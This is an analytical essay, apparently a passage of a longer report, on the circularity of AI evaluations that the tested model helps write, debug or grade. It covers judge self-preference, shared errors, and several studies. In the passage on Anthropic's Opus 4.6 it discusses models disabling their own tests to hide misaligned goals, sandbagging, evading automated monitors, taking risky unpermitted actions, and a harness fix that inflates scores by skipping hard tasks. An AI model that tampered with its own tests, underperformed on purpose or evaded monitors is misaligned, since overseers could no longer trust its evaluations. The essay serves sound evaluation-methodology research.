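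The rule prevented Rocchia from turning a failure of the format into a success, but it could have allowed an author to cancel a result that was bad for the format. By Claude's grades, a plain instruction to be honest did better than the structured record in four logs, and the record did better in none. Rocchia agreed with only one of the four verdicts. The disagreement did not affect the claim, because even four logs were too few for a significant result. The rules also prevented Rocchia from claiming that the two approaches worked equally well.

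### A model that favours itself

In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, tested 17 models on ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese and in English. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 helped design the test, sent the questions, analysed the results and drafted the paper, while Ko scored the answers. Ko warns that the agent may have favoured answers that fit its own training, and recommends repeating the study with an agent from another model family. Ko describes the agent as related to one of the tested models, the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Opus 4.5 itself was also among the 17.

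The paper's acknowledgements include a statement in which the agent mentions "potential conflicts of interest". If the agent had an interest, the OECD would call the conflict actual rather than potential, because the agent was already doing the work. But the statement is weak evidence of an interest, because a model that has learned from thousands of academic papers can write a declaration of interests whether or not it has any.

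A model has no salary or shares. The closest thing it might have to a secondary interest is **self-preference**, a tendency to rate its own or its family's outputs too highly. Researchers have measured this in some models used as judges. More seriously, a model could aim to protect itself or its successors and hide evidence of its own faults. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether models would undermine research into their own safety.

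A judge model can favour its own family's answers without aiming to help that family. In the ICLR simulation, GPT-4o may have favoured answers from the model trained on its text because it rates their style highly. Such a judge would favour any answer in that style, so hiding the models' names would not help. If the judge did aim to help its family, hiding the names would help unless it recognised the style. In either case, the simplest remedy is a judge from another family, although that judge may have preferences of its own.

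### When nobody has an interest

Suppose that a student with no ties to Anthropic tests Claude, that Anthropic knows nothing about the study, and that Claude has no tendency to favour itself. The mistake about Marie Curie could still appear in both Claude's answer key and its answer. This is a shared error. The argument that it can occur without any interest has four premises:

1. A test reveals a model's mistake only if some part of the apparatus is right where the model is wrong.
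2. A model tends to make the same mistakes in different jobs.
3. In a double role, the model does some of the work that the apparatus relies on to be right.
4. None of this depends on what the model, the researcher or the developer wants.

It follows that some of the model's mistakes will probably go unnoticed even if nobody involved has a secondary interest.

The premise about what a test needs is the most secure, although a test does not always need an answer key. A researcher can ask Claude the same question in two different wordings and look for contradictions, which would reveal some mistakes without anyone knowing the right answers. But a program or a person still has to recognise a contradiction correctly, and the method misses any mistake that Claude makes both times.

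A critic could more easily challenge the claim that mistakes carry over from one job to another. Models give different answers on different occasions, and a model may do well at one job and badly at a related one. The study of false assumptions looks at whether a model fails to correct the user. Claude could know exactly which prizes Curie won, write a perfect set of questions, and still fail to speak up when a user gets the prizes wrong. So the danger depends on the fault under study. Using an answer key written by the model being tested is riskier when the test measures what the model knows than when it measures whether the model speaks up.

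Another objection is that the argument would also count against exams that people write for other people, since people share false beliefs too. They do, and a history exam may well reward a popular myth. But a student does not usually write the exam she takes. Two copies of a model also learned everything from the same data, so they probably share more mistakes than two people who grew up in the same country. The argument shows only that shared errors are possible and gives a reason to expect some. How much a good score should count as evidence depends on how often those errors occur.

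Someone who sees a conflict of interest here could reply that a model with a consistent bias in its own favour has something very like an interest, whatever its goals. That may be a reasonable use of the word, but the bias is another possible source of error in the study, and removing it would not correct the shared mistake about Curie.

In Rocchia's study, Claude models graded both GPT-5.6 Sol's answers and the structured records that accompanied them. All 30 records graded as reporting the missing data came with answers graded as mentioning the problem. None of the 70 answers graded as omitting the problem had such a record. The records may have repeated the answers, but Rocchia also suggests that the two judges may share biases, since both were Claude models. A bias in favour of Claude would not explain the pattern, because the answers came from an OpenAI model. *An LLM-Native Psychometric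 Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) makes a similar point about personality tests for models, that agreement between a model's description of itself and a model judge's ratings is not evidence that either agrees with human judgement.

If the model has no interest in the results, "conflict of interest" is only an analogy, though a useful one in some respects. Like a conflict of interest, a double role is a risk whether or not anything goes wrong, and outsiders can rarely tell from the scores whether something has. The mistaken answer key about Curie's prizes raises Claude's score and lowers the score of any rival that answers correctly, just as deliberate favouritism would. But an interest usually has more influence when more money or prestige is at stake, whereas shared errors can spoil a student project as easily as a system card.

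### Recusal and independent checking

The right remedy depends on whether the problem is a conflict of interest or a shared error. The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to remove either the interest or the person. The OECD advises officials to dispose of the interest, restrict it or abstain from the decision, and warns that declaring it does not resolve the conflict. Recusal can also be partial, as in the rules of two American heart associations cited by Bak-Coleman, which let panel members with a relevant tie join a discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. A study could similarly let a model suggest questions while someone else decides which ones to use.

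Recusing a model does not necessarily remove an error that it shares with its replacement. If the student has Gemini write the answer key instead of Claude, any favouritism towards Claude disappears. But Gemini may make the same mistake about Curie, and then the key is still wrong. The student needs to check it against a source that does not depend on either model, such as the Nobel Foundation's list of laureates.

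Checking the answer key does not remove the company's interest in the results. If an Anthropic employee checked every answer against the list of Nobel laureates and corrected all the mistakes, the company would still be choosing which questions to ask its own model, and it would benefit from choosing ones that Claude answers well.

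## Whether a test the model helped build can still be evidence about it

Errors can be shared without any motive, so removing every conflict of interest would not answer the more general objection that the procedure is circular. Readers trust Claude's score because they trust the test, and they trust the test because they assume that Claude, which helped build it, is competent. Scientists had a similar problem long before language models. They often have to judge a new instrument by its results and the results by the instrument, and philosophers and sociologists have argued since the 1980s about how they do this.

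### The experimenter's regress

The sociologist Harry Collins called this problem the experimenter's regress in *Changing Order* (1985). As Franklin (1999) summarizes it in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress*, a correct result is one that comes from a good apparatus, and a good apparatus is one that gives correct results.

Collins's main example is the physicist Joseph Weber, who reported detecting gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. Six other experiments found none. To decide who was right, physicists needed to know which detectors worked. But a working detector was one that would pick up the waves if they were there, and nobody knew whether they were. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*, Collins thinks that the facts alone did not end the dispute, and that the scientists' careers, the interests of their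 community and the expected usefulness of each answer for later work also helped to end it.

Allan Franklin, a physicist who became a philosopher of science, replies that physicists had good reasons to side against Weber. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) lists them. The critics put pulses of known energy into their detectors, and their analysis detected the pulses while Weber's method missed them. They also ran Weber's method on their own data and still saw no waves. Weber's program contained an error that created false matches between his two detectors, and he once reported matches between recordings made four hours apart.

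Collins was not persuaded. According to a Cardiff University web page on his work, the pulses need not have settled anything, because Weber could have denied that an electrical pulse affects a detector as a gravitational wave does. Franklin answers in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that this dispute was unusual. In most experiments, he argues, the substitute signal is clearly good enough, and when this is unclear, physicists work hard to find out.

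For many tests of language models, Franklin's answer is enough. A researcher can run the harness for the study of false assumptions on a program that never corrects anyone, which should score zero, and on one that always does, which should get full marks on the questions with false assumptions. This check works no matter who wrote the harness. Collins's objection matters more when nobody has a clear natural example of the fault. To check whether a test can find hidden goals, researchers can train a model to have one and see if the test finds it. But a sceptic can reply, as Weber might have, that a planted goal may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

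In *Epistemology of Experimental Physics*, Boyd accepts that calibration always relies on some earlier procedure. She argues that in practice physicists stop the regress by adopting tentative assumptions, which later results can show to be wrong. So a study may start by provisionally trusting Claude's code, provided that something in the study could show that the trust was a mistake.

### Independence and the thermometer

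Under the philosopher Peter Kosso's stricter rule, an observation may depend on a theory, but that theory should be independent of the one being tested. For example, astronomers who use a telescope to test a theory of planetary motion rely on optics, which does not depend on how planets move. *Objective Evidence* (Kosso 1992) describes ourselves and the world as the two possible sources of our ideas, and says that standards of objectivity should reduce our own contribution so that we can detect the world's.

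This rule is hard to follow when the model is both the object of the study and a tool for building it, and researchers may break it without noticing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* points out that a thermometer reading depends on theoretical claims about thermometers even if the person reading it has never thought about them. Likewise, a researcher who uses Claude's answer key depends on Claude's beliefs about Marie Curie, whether or not the researcher has considered them.

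Franklin, Anderson and colleagues (1989), in *Can a Theory-Laden Observation Test the Theory*, replied to the demand for independence with an example. Suppose someone uses a mercury thermometer to test whether objects expand when heated. The thermometer works only if mercury expands when heated, so the instrument depends on the hypothesis. The experimenter can still use it after comparing it with a constant-volume gas thermometer, which measures the pressure of a gas that cannot expand.

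Even without that comparison, the experimenter can learn something by putting the mercury thermometer beside a metal rod and changing the temperature of both, without knowing whether they are getting hotter or colder. If the mercury rises while the rod shrinks, the hypothesis that everything expands with heat must be false, because either they got hotter and the rod shrank, or they got colder and the mercury expanded. If the mercury rises and the rod grows, the result fits the hypothesis, but it would also occur if both had cooled and both expand in the cold. The unfavourable result is therefore reliable even if mercury expands when it cools, which the hypothesis rules out, but the favourable one is not.

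Ritson and Staley (2020) argue in *How uncertainty can save measurement from circularity and holism* that a result can support an assumption that physicists used to obtain it. In their example, physicists on the ATLAS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider measured how often colliding protons produce particles called W and Z bosons. To do this, they had to simulate the collisions, which meant assuming how a proton's momentum is divided among the particles inside it. They then used the measurements to test competing assumptions about that division.

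Ritson and Staley think this is harmless if physicists repeat the calculation with plausible alternative assumptions and add any change in the result to the margin of error. The change was small in the ATLAS case, where the assumptions about momentum added at most 0.1% to the uncertainty of a correction whose total uncertainty was between 1% and 1.9%. The ratio of positive to negative W bosons was 1.295, with a margin of error of about 0.010, which was narrow enough to favour some sets of assumptions over others. One of the favoured sets was a successor to one used in some of the simulations. The ratio of W to Z bosons had a wider margin and could not distinguish between the competing sets.

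The same method would work for the study of false assumptions. If Claude scores 80% with its own answer key and 79% with keys from several other sources, the result hardly depends on Claude's key. If the scores range from 65% to 80%, the researcher should report the range. The method depends on which alternative keys the researcher chooses. If every key contains the same mistake about Curie, switching keys will not change the score, and the margin of error will be too narrow.

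### A gauge that checks itself

Some circular checks are worthless because they cannot fail. In *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000), the philosopher Jonathan Vogel imagined a driver who trusts her fuel gauge although she has no evidence that it works. Each time the gauge reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and then counts the reading as correct. After a few weeks the gauge has a perfect record and she concludes that it is reliable, but she has never checked the tank in any other way. Philosophers call this **bootstrapping**. Stewart Cohen raised the same problem in *Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (2002), for someone who concludes that her colour vision works because everything that looks red to her is, according to her own eyes, red. Both philosophers think that nobody can learn that a source is reliable so easily, and they count it against a theory of knowledge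 if it implies that people can.

William Alston described the general pattern in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986). An argument is **epistemically circular** if it relies on a source of beliefs to show that the same source is reliable. Such an argument breaks no rule of logic, because its conclusion is not one of its premises. Alston thought it could even justify its conclusion if the source was in fact reliable. But it does not help someone who doubts the source, since a fortune-teller could use a crystal ball to confirm that crystal balls are accurate.

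A researcher who checks a harness Claude wrote only by asking Claude whether it is correct is in the position of Alston's believer. If Claude is a good judge of code, the researcher may well be right to trust what Claude says, but a reader who doubts Claude's judgment learns nothing from the answer. A researcher who compares Claude's answers with a key Claude wrote is closer to Vogel's driver, though in a slightly better position, because Claude sometimes contradicts itself and the comparison would show the contradictions.

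### Whether the test could have gone against the model

These cases suggest that asking whether a test could have come out against the model is more useful than asking whether the test is circular. Vogel's driver could not have found a faulty gauge by her method. Measurements made with the mercury thermometer could have refuted the hypothesis that the thermometer depended on. Around 1900, physicists described their measurements of radiation from hot objects in the language of classical physics, but the results still contradicted classical predictions.

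An experiment can fail this standard without any circularity. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a particle experiment originally designed to record a collision only if it produced a muon, a heavier relative of the electron. The physicists later wanted to look for weak neutral currents, an interaction that does not produce a muon. With the original design, they could have run the experiment for years without seeing a neutral current, and that would not have been evidence against neutral currents, so they changed the design before running it.

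A test's value as evidence depends on how probable a bad result would be if the model had the flaw. The bare possibility of a bad result isn't enough, because almost any test might go against a model by luck. As an invented example, suppose that 200 of every 1,000 models have a certain flaw, and that a test gives the right answer 90% of the time whether or not the flaw is there. The test passes 720 of the 800 sound models and 20 of the 200 flawed ones, so a model that passes has a 2.7% chance (20 in 740) of having the flaw. The test fails 180 flawed models and 80 sound ones, so a model that fails has a 69% chance of having it.

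Now suppose that the model helps to build the test, and that in half of the flawed models the flaw also disables the test, so the model always passes. This would happen if the same false belief went into both the answers and the answer key. Of the 200 flawed models, 100 pass because the test is disabled and another 10 pass by ordinary error, so 110 of the 830 models that pass are flawed, or 13%. The test still fails 90 flawed models and 80 sound ones, so a model that fails has a 53% chance of being flawed.

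A pass has lost much more of its value as evidence than a fail has. If the chance of a flaw is 20% before the test, a pass used to reduce it to 2.7% and now reduces it only to 13%. A fail used to raise it to 69% and still raises it to 53%. A pass used to be nine times as likely from a sound model as from a flawed one, and is now only 1.6 times as likely. A fail used to be nine times as likely from a flawed model as from a sound one, and is still 4.5 times as likely. A disabled test never fails a model, so every fail comes from a working test, though some are false alarms. A pass can come from a working or a disabled test, and nobody can tell which from the pass alone.

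A bad result from a test that the model helped build is usually more convincing than a good one. If Claude writes the questions and the answer key and still gets many of the answers wrong, writing the test probably did not help its score much.

### When a bad result is no safer than a good one

The advantage of bad results disappears if the flaw disables the test often enough. The table keeps the example's invented figures and varies only how often the flaw disables the test.

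| How often the flaw disables the test | Chance of a flaw after a pass | Chance of a flaw after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.7% | 69% |
| 50% of the time | 13% | 53% |
| 80% of the time | 19% | 31% |
| 89% of the time | 20% | 20% |
| Always | 22% | 0% |

If the flaw disables the test about 89% of the time, the test provides no evidence about it, because the chance of a flaw stays at 20% whether the model passes or fails. If the flaw always disables the test, only sound models can fail, by false alarm, so a failure proves that the model doesn't have the flaw. A model that wanted to hide something and was able to alter the test would produce this pattern.

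A bad result also means less if the model's ordinary mistakes make the test too harsh. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that an experiment never tests one hypothesis alone, so a failed prediction shows that at least one assumption in the group is wrong, but not which one. Opus 4.5, for instance, scored low on CORE-Bench partly because the grader was too strict. If mistakes in the test raise the share of sound models that fail from 10% to 30% in the numerical example, the chance that a failing model is flawed drops from 69% to 43%. If the flaw also disables the test half the time, the chance drops to 27%.

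People can also remove bad results themselves. A team that gets a surprisingly low score will look for a bug, but may stop looking once it gets the score it hoped for. When Einstein and the Dutch physicist de Haas measured a magnetic property of the electron, they stopped looking for errors once their value agreed with their theory. Others had to repeat the experiment many times to reach the accepted value, which disagreed with the theory. The danger is greater if the model under test does the debugging, because it may attribute its own failures to the harness. Each failure wrongly excused this way counts as a pass for a flawed model, which has the same effect as disabling the test.

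In a test of whether a model could help with a dangerous task, a low score is reassuring, but a bug or a model that holds back could produce it. Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4.6 from different points in training and used the best score any of them achieved, which gives some protection against a single misleadingly low score. The test setup can still hide what a model can do. On one automated research task, Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one. By contrast, it solved nearly all of Cybench, a set of security challenges, when it had 30 attempts at each, and a model sabotaging the harness to look harmless would not explain that result.

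Comparisons between models mix favourable and unfavourable results. If Claude helped build a test on which Claude beats Gemini, Gemini's low score is a favourable result for Claude, and readers should treat it with the same caution as Claude's own high score.

### Anthropic's two reasons for discounting the risk

These arguments apply to Opus 4.6, which helped debug its own tests. Anthropic discounted the risk of interference because of what it believed about the model's training and because it found no evidence of misaligned goals.

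The belief about training does not rest on the tests that Opus 4.6 helped to debug, so it is not directly circular. But part of what a developer knows about its training methods must come from testing its earlier models, and if those models also helped with their own tests, some of the original doubt carries over. This is less troubling if people wrote most of the older tests, and more troubling with each generation that relies on the one before. Outsiders also have little basis for judging the belief, because the statement doesn't give the evidence for it.

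The lack of evidence of misaligned goals is the more obviously circular reason. Its value depends on whether the tests would have found such goals if the model had them. Within days of the release, one critic objected that Anthropic was using the possible source of the problem to look for the problem, and that it had promised to monitor the risk without describing any specific safeguard. The first objection is sound for any evidence that came through software Opus 4.6 had worked on. It is also more serious for misaligned goals than for most faults, because a model with a dangerous goal would have a reason to disable the test, while a model with a false belief about Curie would do so only by accident.

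How much of the evidence came through that software is hard to determine. Anthropic's warning mentions infrastructure for measuring capabilities, while the search for misaligned goals belongs mostly to a separate alignment assessment. But the company describes the work as debugging the model's "own evaluation infrastructure" and does not list the parts. The alignment assessment includes automated audits of thousands of transcripts, which depend on a good deal of software. It also includes several other kinds of evidence:

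- Anthropic collected reports from employees who used the model before release, and analysed its behaviour in an outside pilot. These did not need a test harness, although a model that was hiding its goals might behave well in ordinary work.
- Researchers used interpretability methods, which examine the activity inside a model instead of its answers. A model would find it harder to fake this evidence, but the tools are software too.
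- The UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Andon Labs ran tests from outside the company. They are the most independent of Anthropic's infrastructure, but Apollo could draw little from its tests because the model so often recognised that it was being tested.

The best defence of Anthropic starts from the variety of its evidence. In *Producing a Robust Body of Data with a Single Technique*, Gandenberger quotes the philosopher Sylvia Culp, who made a similar point about laboratory techniques. She argued that scientists can escape their dependence on theory by using several techniques that each depend on theory "in a different way". A misaligned Opus 4.6 would have had to get through the audits undetected, deceive the employees and outside testers, and keep its internal activity from giving it away. It would also have had to alter code in front of engineers who wanted the code to work,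 in separate sessions with no shared memory.

With the invented figures, if a model passes the test that the flaw disables half the time, the chance that it has the flaw is 13%. If it then passes a second test that it had no part in building, and that is right 90% of the time, the chance falls to 1.7%. An inconclusive test, like Apollo's, leaves the chance at 13%.

Another point in Anthropic's favour is that its assessment found problems with the model. The model sometimes took risky actions without permission, and it had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors. These problems would probably not have shown up if the model had thoroughly corrupted the assessment. But the finding about monitors also weakens Anthropic's case, because a model that is good at escaping notice is more likely to get away with altering a test.

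Anthropic's conclusion is probably right for Opus 4.6, but mostly because of the belief about training. Suppose, for illustration, that this belief puts the chance of dangerous goals at 1%. A clean result would reduce it to about 0.1% if the test were fully independent and to about 0.6% if such goals disabled the test half the time, and would leave it at roughly 1% if they always disabled it. All of these are low. Someone who started at 20% would end up at 2.7%, 13% or 22%, and would have good reason to be dissatisfied with the last two. So Anthropic's statement that it found no evidence should reassure people who already trust its training, but others should be reassured only as far as the outside tests, the pilots and the interpretability work support it.

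Both reasons concern a model with goals of its own, not ordinary mistakes. Anthropic's other worry, that teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand, applies even to a model with no goals. If Opus 4.6 had fixed a crashing harness by making it skip the tasks that ran too long, and those were the hardest, its score would have gone up. Good training in values would not have prevented this, and an alignment assessment would not have looked for it. To catch the mistake, someone would have had to read the change or notice the missing tasks.

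## Test items and grades produced by the model under study

Researchers can directly measure some effects of a model's double role. They can compare its scores on questions it wrote with its scores on questions from other sources, and compare the grades it gives its own answers with the grades other graders give the same answers.

### Questions the model wrote

Software projects depend on other software, and each project states which versions it accepts. A program called a resolver decides whether a given version qualifies, and its rules can be surprising. In Cargo, the package manager for the programming language Rust, ">1" means version 2.0.0 or later, so version 1.0.5 does not qualify, though language models often say it does. *SemVerBench* (Chen and Liu, 2026) tested how well models know such rules.

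Chen and Liu's benchmark has 240 yes-or-no questions, 80 for each of three package systems. A quarter of the questions come from the systems' official test suites. Claude, GPT and Gemini models each wrote another quarter from the same prompt, which asked for challenging cases on set topics. Chen and Liu discarded the models' suggested answers. They computed each answer with two resolvers written by different programmers, and kept a question only if both gave the same answer. Then they asked six models from the same three families every question three times.

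| Model | Own family's questions (60) | Other families' questions (120) | Official questions (60) | Own minus other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 86.9% | 98.3% | +3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.4% | 81.7% | 99.4% | +2.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 79.4% | 74.7% | 92.8% | +4.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.4% | 74.4% | 95.6% | +10.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.6% | 72.2% | 95.6% | +8.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.0% | 83.9% | 93.9% | −13.9 |

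Five of the six models did better on their own family's questions, but none of those gaps is statistically significant. The sixth, Gemini, did significantly worse on its own questions (p = 0.02). Chen and Liu conclude that there is no significant self-favouritism.

The small samples weaken that conclusion. For a model that gets about 80% of questions right, the gap between its scores on its own 60 questions and on the other 120 would have to be roughly 12 points to be statistically significant. If a model had a real advantage of ten points, a study of this size would miss it about two times in three. Gemini's result could also be due to chance, since six independent comparisons would produce at least one result as extreme as p = 0.02 about 11% of the time even if no model had a real advantage.

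The comparison also does not separate favouritism from question difficulty. Suppose Gemini wrote harder questions, and every model scores 85% on the questions from Claude and GPT and 70% on Gemini's. Claude and GPT models would each score 85% on their own family's questions and 77.5% on the others, while Gemini would score 70% on its own and 85% on the others. The real table looks much like this, so harder questions from Gemini could explain most of it even if no model had an advantage on its own family's questions.

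Averaging over the three families removes the effect of difficulty if a hard set of questions lowers every model's score by about the same amount. The mean gap is +2.9 points for the Claude models, +7.7 for the GPT models and −13.9 for Gemini, which averages to −1.1. That average is uncertain by several points either way, but on this evidence the models gained little or nothing, on average, from answering questions written by their own family.

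Peiwen Yuan and colleagues (2025) reported the opposite in *Silencer*, where models scored too high on benchmarks they generated themselves. They traced the inflation to the subjects a model chooses, its writing style and the wrong answers it puts in the key. *SemVerBench* leaves little room for any of these because Chen and Liu set the topics, every question has the same short form, and the resolvers supply the key.

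The resolvers probably matter most, judging by GPT-5.1's results. Python's version rules treat 2 as 2.0, so version 2 satisfies the constraint "==2.0.*", which accepts any version beginning with 2.0. Chen and Liu wrote a separate set of 67 questions about such constraints, including 26 difficult ones whose correct answer is yes. GPT-5.1 got all 26 wrong and Claude Opus 4.6 got all 26 right. If GPT-5.1 had written the answer key from its own knowledge, it would have scored 26 out of 26 and Opus 4.6 would have scored zero.

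Having a different model write the answer key would correct that mistake but not all others. The benchmark has 27 questions on how Cargo rounds up constraints such as ">1", and all six models scored between 59% and 63% on them. A key written by any of the six would therefore have had about ten wrong answers.

A test with a correct answer key can still miss a model's errors if it leaves out the questions the model gets wrong. The main benchmark has only seven questions about Python constraints that end in an asterisk, and the extent of GPT-5.1's problem with them became clear when Chen and Liu wrote more. A model that wrongly treats version 2 as failing "==2.0.*" has no indication that the question is hard, so it may leave it out of a list of challenging cases. The official test suites were written for software and don't share a model's gaps, but they are public code that the models have probably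 seen in training, which may be why every model scored above 92% on them.

### Measuring self-preference

A program can determine the correct answer to a version-constraint question, but no such program exists for grading prose. When a model judge grades prose answers from its own model family, researchers therefore have to estimate how much it favours them.

A judge has a **self-preference** if it favors its own answers by more than a fair grader would. Giving its own answers the highest marks isn't enough to show this, because they may be the best. Suppose Claude gives its own answers an average of 8.0 out of 10 and Gemini's answers 7.0, while careful human graders give them 7.5 and 7.2. Claude leads by 1.0 point on its own grades and by 0.3 on the human ones, so its self-preference is 0.7. A judge that is equally generous to everyone does not appear biased, because the calculation compares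 the two gaps. The estimate depends on the human grades being right, and people disagree about prose.

Researchers also want to know whether the judge is responding to the name on an answer or to something in the text. They can separate the two by showing it the same answers with the true author's name, with no name, and with a false name. In the invented example below, human graders rate the two sets of answers equally.

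| What the Claude judge sees | Mark for Claude's answers | Mark for Gemini's answers | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true authors | 8.0 | 6.6 | +1.4 |
| No authors | 7.6 | 7.0 | +0.6 |
| The names swapped | 7.2 | 7.4 | −0.2 |

With no names, the judge still prefers Claude's answers by 0.6 points, which must come from the text. Correct names raise this lead by 0.8 points, and swapped names lower it by the same amount. Hiding the names in this example therefore removes more than half of the bias but leaves the rest. The swapped condition works only if the judge treats the label as correct. A judge that recognises its own writing may ignore the label, and one that picks up signs of a fairness test may mark more carefully than usual.

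*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), by Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng, was an early study of models' preference for their own text. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 compared summaries of news articles without being told who wrote them. The models recognised their own summaries more often than chance, and tended to prefer them to summaries that people considered about as good. Panickssery and colleagues then trained models to become better or worse at recognising their own work, and found that self-preference increased roughly linearly with recognition ability. They took this as evidence that recognition helps to cause the bias, and ran further controls to test simpler explanations.

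Koki Wataoka and colleagues, in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), proposed a different cause. They found that judges gave higher marks than people did to text the judge could easily predict, whoever had written it. A model's own text is usually easy for it to predict, so a judge could favour its own text without recognising it. Rewording the answers might prevent recognition, but it would not help much if the new wording were just as predictable. All these models are now old, so the size of their bias is weak evidence about current judges.

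Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, included an evaluation of whether models favour themselves when they make decisions. Later that year Anthropic repeated the evaluation with Bloom, a tool in which models write the test scenarios, play them out and grade the results. The models ranked in the same order, with Sonnet 4.5 the least biased. Anthropic also found that the older Claude Sonnet 4 became less biased when it reasoned for longer, because it more often noticed the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option, not because it chose more evenly among the other options. Declining is good behaviour in an assistant, but in a study it would create missing data, and someone else would have to grade those answers.

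The preference can extend beyond a model's own family. The Decoder's *Language models tend to favor other LLMs* describes work by Goel and colleagues, who measured how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy predicts. If two models each get 80 of 100 questions right and make their mistakes independently, they should share about four mistakes. If they share 15, their errors are correlated. Goel and colleagues found that judge models gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' actual performance.

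In a comparison of more than 130 models, mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. A judge from a different company may therefore still favour some of the models it grades, which limits its value as a control. *SemVerBench* contains a small example of such overlap. On 20 questions about how npm, the JavaScript package system, rounds constraints, all six models from three companies got exactly 16 right.

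### A judge that was also a subject

*The Granularity Gap*, Patrick Keough's study of sycophancy in Gemini models, gives unusually full details of a judge grading its own answers. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview scored each response three times on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most sycophantic. Its own responses averaged 1.42, and those of the older Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 1.43. Keough concludes from this that the newest generation had only returned to the older model's level.

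Keough checked whether the judge favoured its own generation of models, the newest, and found that it scored them as 0.057 points more sycophantic than the others, after controlling for prompt type and safety instructions (standard error 0.022, p = 0.01). But the test uses only the judge's own scores, so it would give about the same result if those models were really 0.2 points more sycophantic and the judge scored them 0.14 points too low. Estimating self-preference requires a second grader, as in the example with human marks.

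DeepSeek V3, a model from a Chinese company, also scored 582 responses. Higher scores are worse, and DeepSeek's were 0.34 points lower on average, so the Gemini judge was the stricter of the two. A strict judge can still favour its own responses, so it is more useful to compare its scores for two closely related models. Gemini's scores were 0.481 points above DeepSeek's on the judge's own responses and 0.539 points above on those of Gemini 3.0 Pro Low. Measured against DeepSeek, the judge was therefore 0.058 points more lenient on its own responses than on the related model's. Keough calls this difference "inside noise", since it rests on about 54 comparisons for each model.

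With only 54 pairs for each model, a fairly large bias could go unnoticed. If the gap between the two judges' scores varies by about one point from response to response, the comparison could reliably detect only a bias of about half a point or more, and could easily miss one of 0.3. A bias of 0.3 would be enough to undermine the claim that Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview matches Gemini 2.0 Flash. The study's larger finding is less vulnerable to such a bias. Without safety instructions, the middle generation, Gemini 2.5, scored 0.74 points worse than Gemini 2.0, and neither group includes the judge.

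The study also has no record of which judge gave which scores. One of its programs switched permanently to Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning turned off, if the main judge ran out of quota. Another, which produced part of the data, used Gemini 3 Flash Preview as the judge. Keough looked for a sudden change in how often the three votes agreed, which a switch might have caused, and found none, but describes this as weak evidence.

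The gap in the records affects the test for favouritism, which compares responses from "the judge's own generation" with the rest. If Gemini 2.5 Pro scored some responses, the judge's own generation for those was 2.5, and the test put them in the wrong group. Recording the judge model's name beside each score would have prevented the problem.

Keough also compared the judge with human raters on 73 responses, chosen because the judge's three votes disagreed. Five raters, including Keough and three members of Keough's family, made 236 ratings. The judge agreed well with the raters' consensus (a kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), though the raters agreed much less with one another. Keough treats the comparison as a check on consistency, not as independent proof.

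### Systems tuned to the judge that scores them

Self-preference affects how a judge grades text that already exists, but a more serious problem arises when the system under test can consult the judge, or a similar model, before it answers. Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search engines, have examined this closely because their field has long relied on people to judge whether a document is relevant to a query, as in TREC, an annual series of evaluations run by NIST. Language models can now make these judgements far more cheaply, but search systems also use language models to rank documents. If both use similar models and prompts, a system can rank documents by almost the same standard later used to score it.

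Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz argued in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) that scores become circular when models both rank the results and judge them. They were responding to research in which model judgements ranked the systems in a TREC evaluation in nearly the same order as human judgements did. Clarke and Dietz accepted that the two rankings were similar overall but objected that the rankings agreed less about the best systems, which are the ones researchers most want to compare. One entry in the evaluation used a model's relevance judgements for its final ranking, and it placed much higher when a model judged the results than when people did.

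A judge's errors can inflate a model's score more when the model uses a copy of the judge to choose its answer. Suppose that Claude is answering a hard question with a false assumption, and that only 20% of its drafts correct the assumption. The judge again misjudges 10% of the drafts that correct it and 10% of those that don't. If Claude submits its first draft, the judge gives credit 26% of the time, six points too often. Now suppose that Claude writes up to ten drafts, shows each one to a copy of the judge, and submits the first that gets credit. The judge will credit an answer 95% of the time, but people would find a correction in only about 66% of the submitted answers, because only about 69% of credited drafts contain one.

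Consulting the judge raised the true rate from 20% to 66%, but it also increased the error in the score from six points to 29, because Claude kept searching until it found either a good answer or one of the judge's mistakes. The judge was as accurate as before on ordinary answers, which is what a researcher would normally measure before the study, but that accuracy no longer applies to the answers it receives. A rival that uses no judge would have its score inflated by only six points under the same conditions, so comparing the two would be unfair.

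*Insider Knowledge* (Dietz et al., 2026) tests a stronger version of the problem in systems that search for documents and write a report from them. Judges commonly grade these reports by counting the key facts, called nuggets, that they contain. Dietz and colleagues altered one of their own systems to write for the judge, and it achieved nearly perfect scores when it had access to parts of the evaluation, such as the judge's prompt or the list of nuggets, or could predict them. They recommend keeping the evaluation secret from the systems and using more than one method of grading.

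If Claude writes the grading criteria and also answers the questions, the answering copy can often guess the criteria without a leak, because it would have written similar ones. Models that reason before they answer already review their own drafts, which resembles the ten-draft example even if nobody intended it. The effect is probably smaller than in that example, because a model reviewing its draft does not see the judge's verdict, but it may not be zero. Comparing the judge's grades with human grades on the answers the model submitted would reveal it.

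### A model's rating of its own contribution

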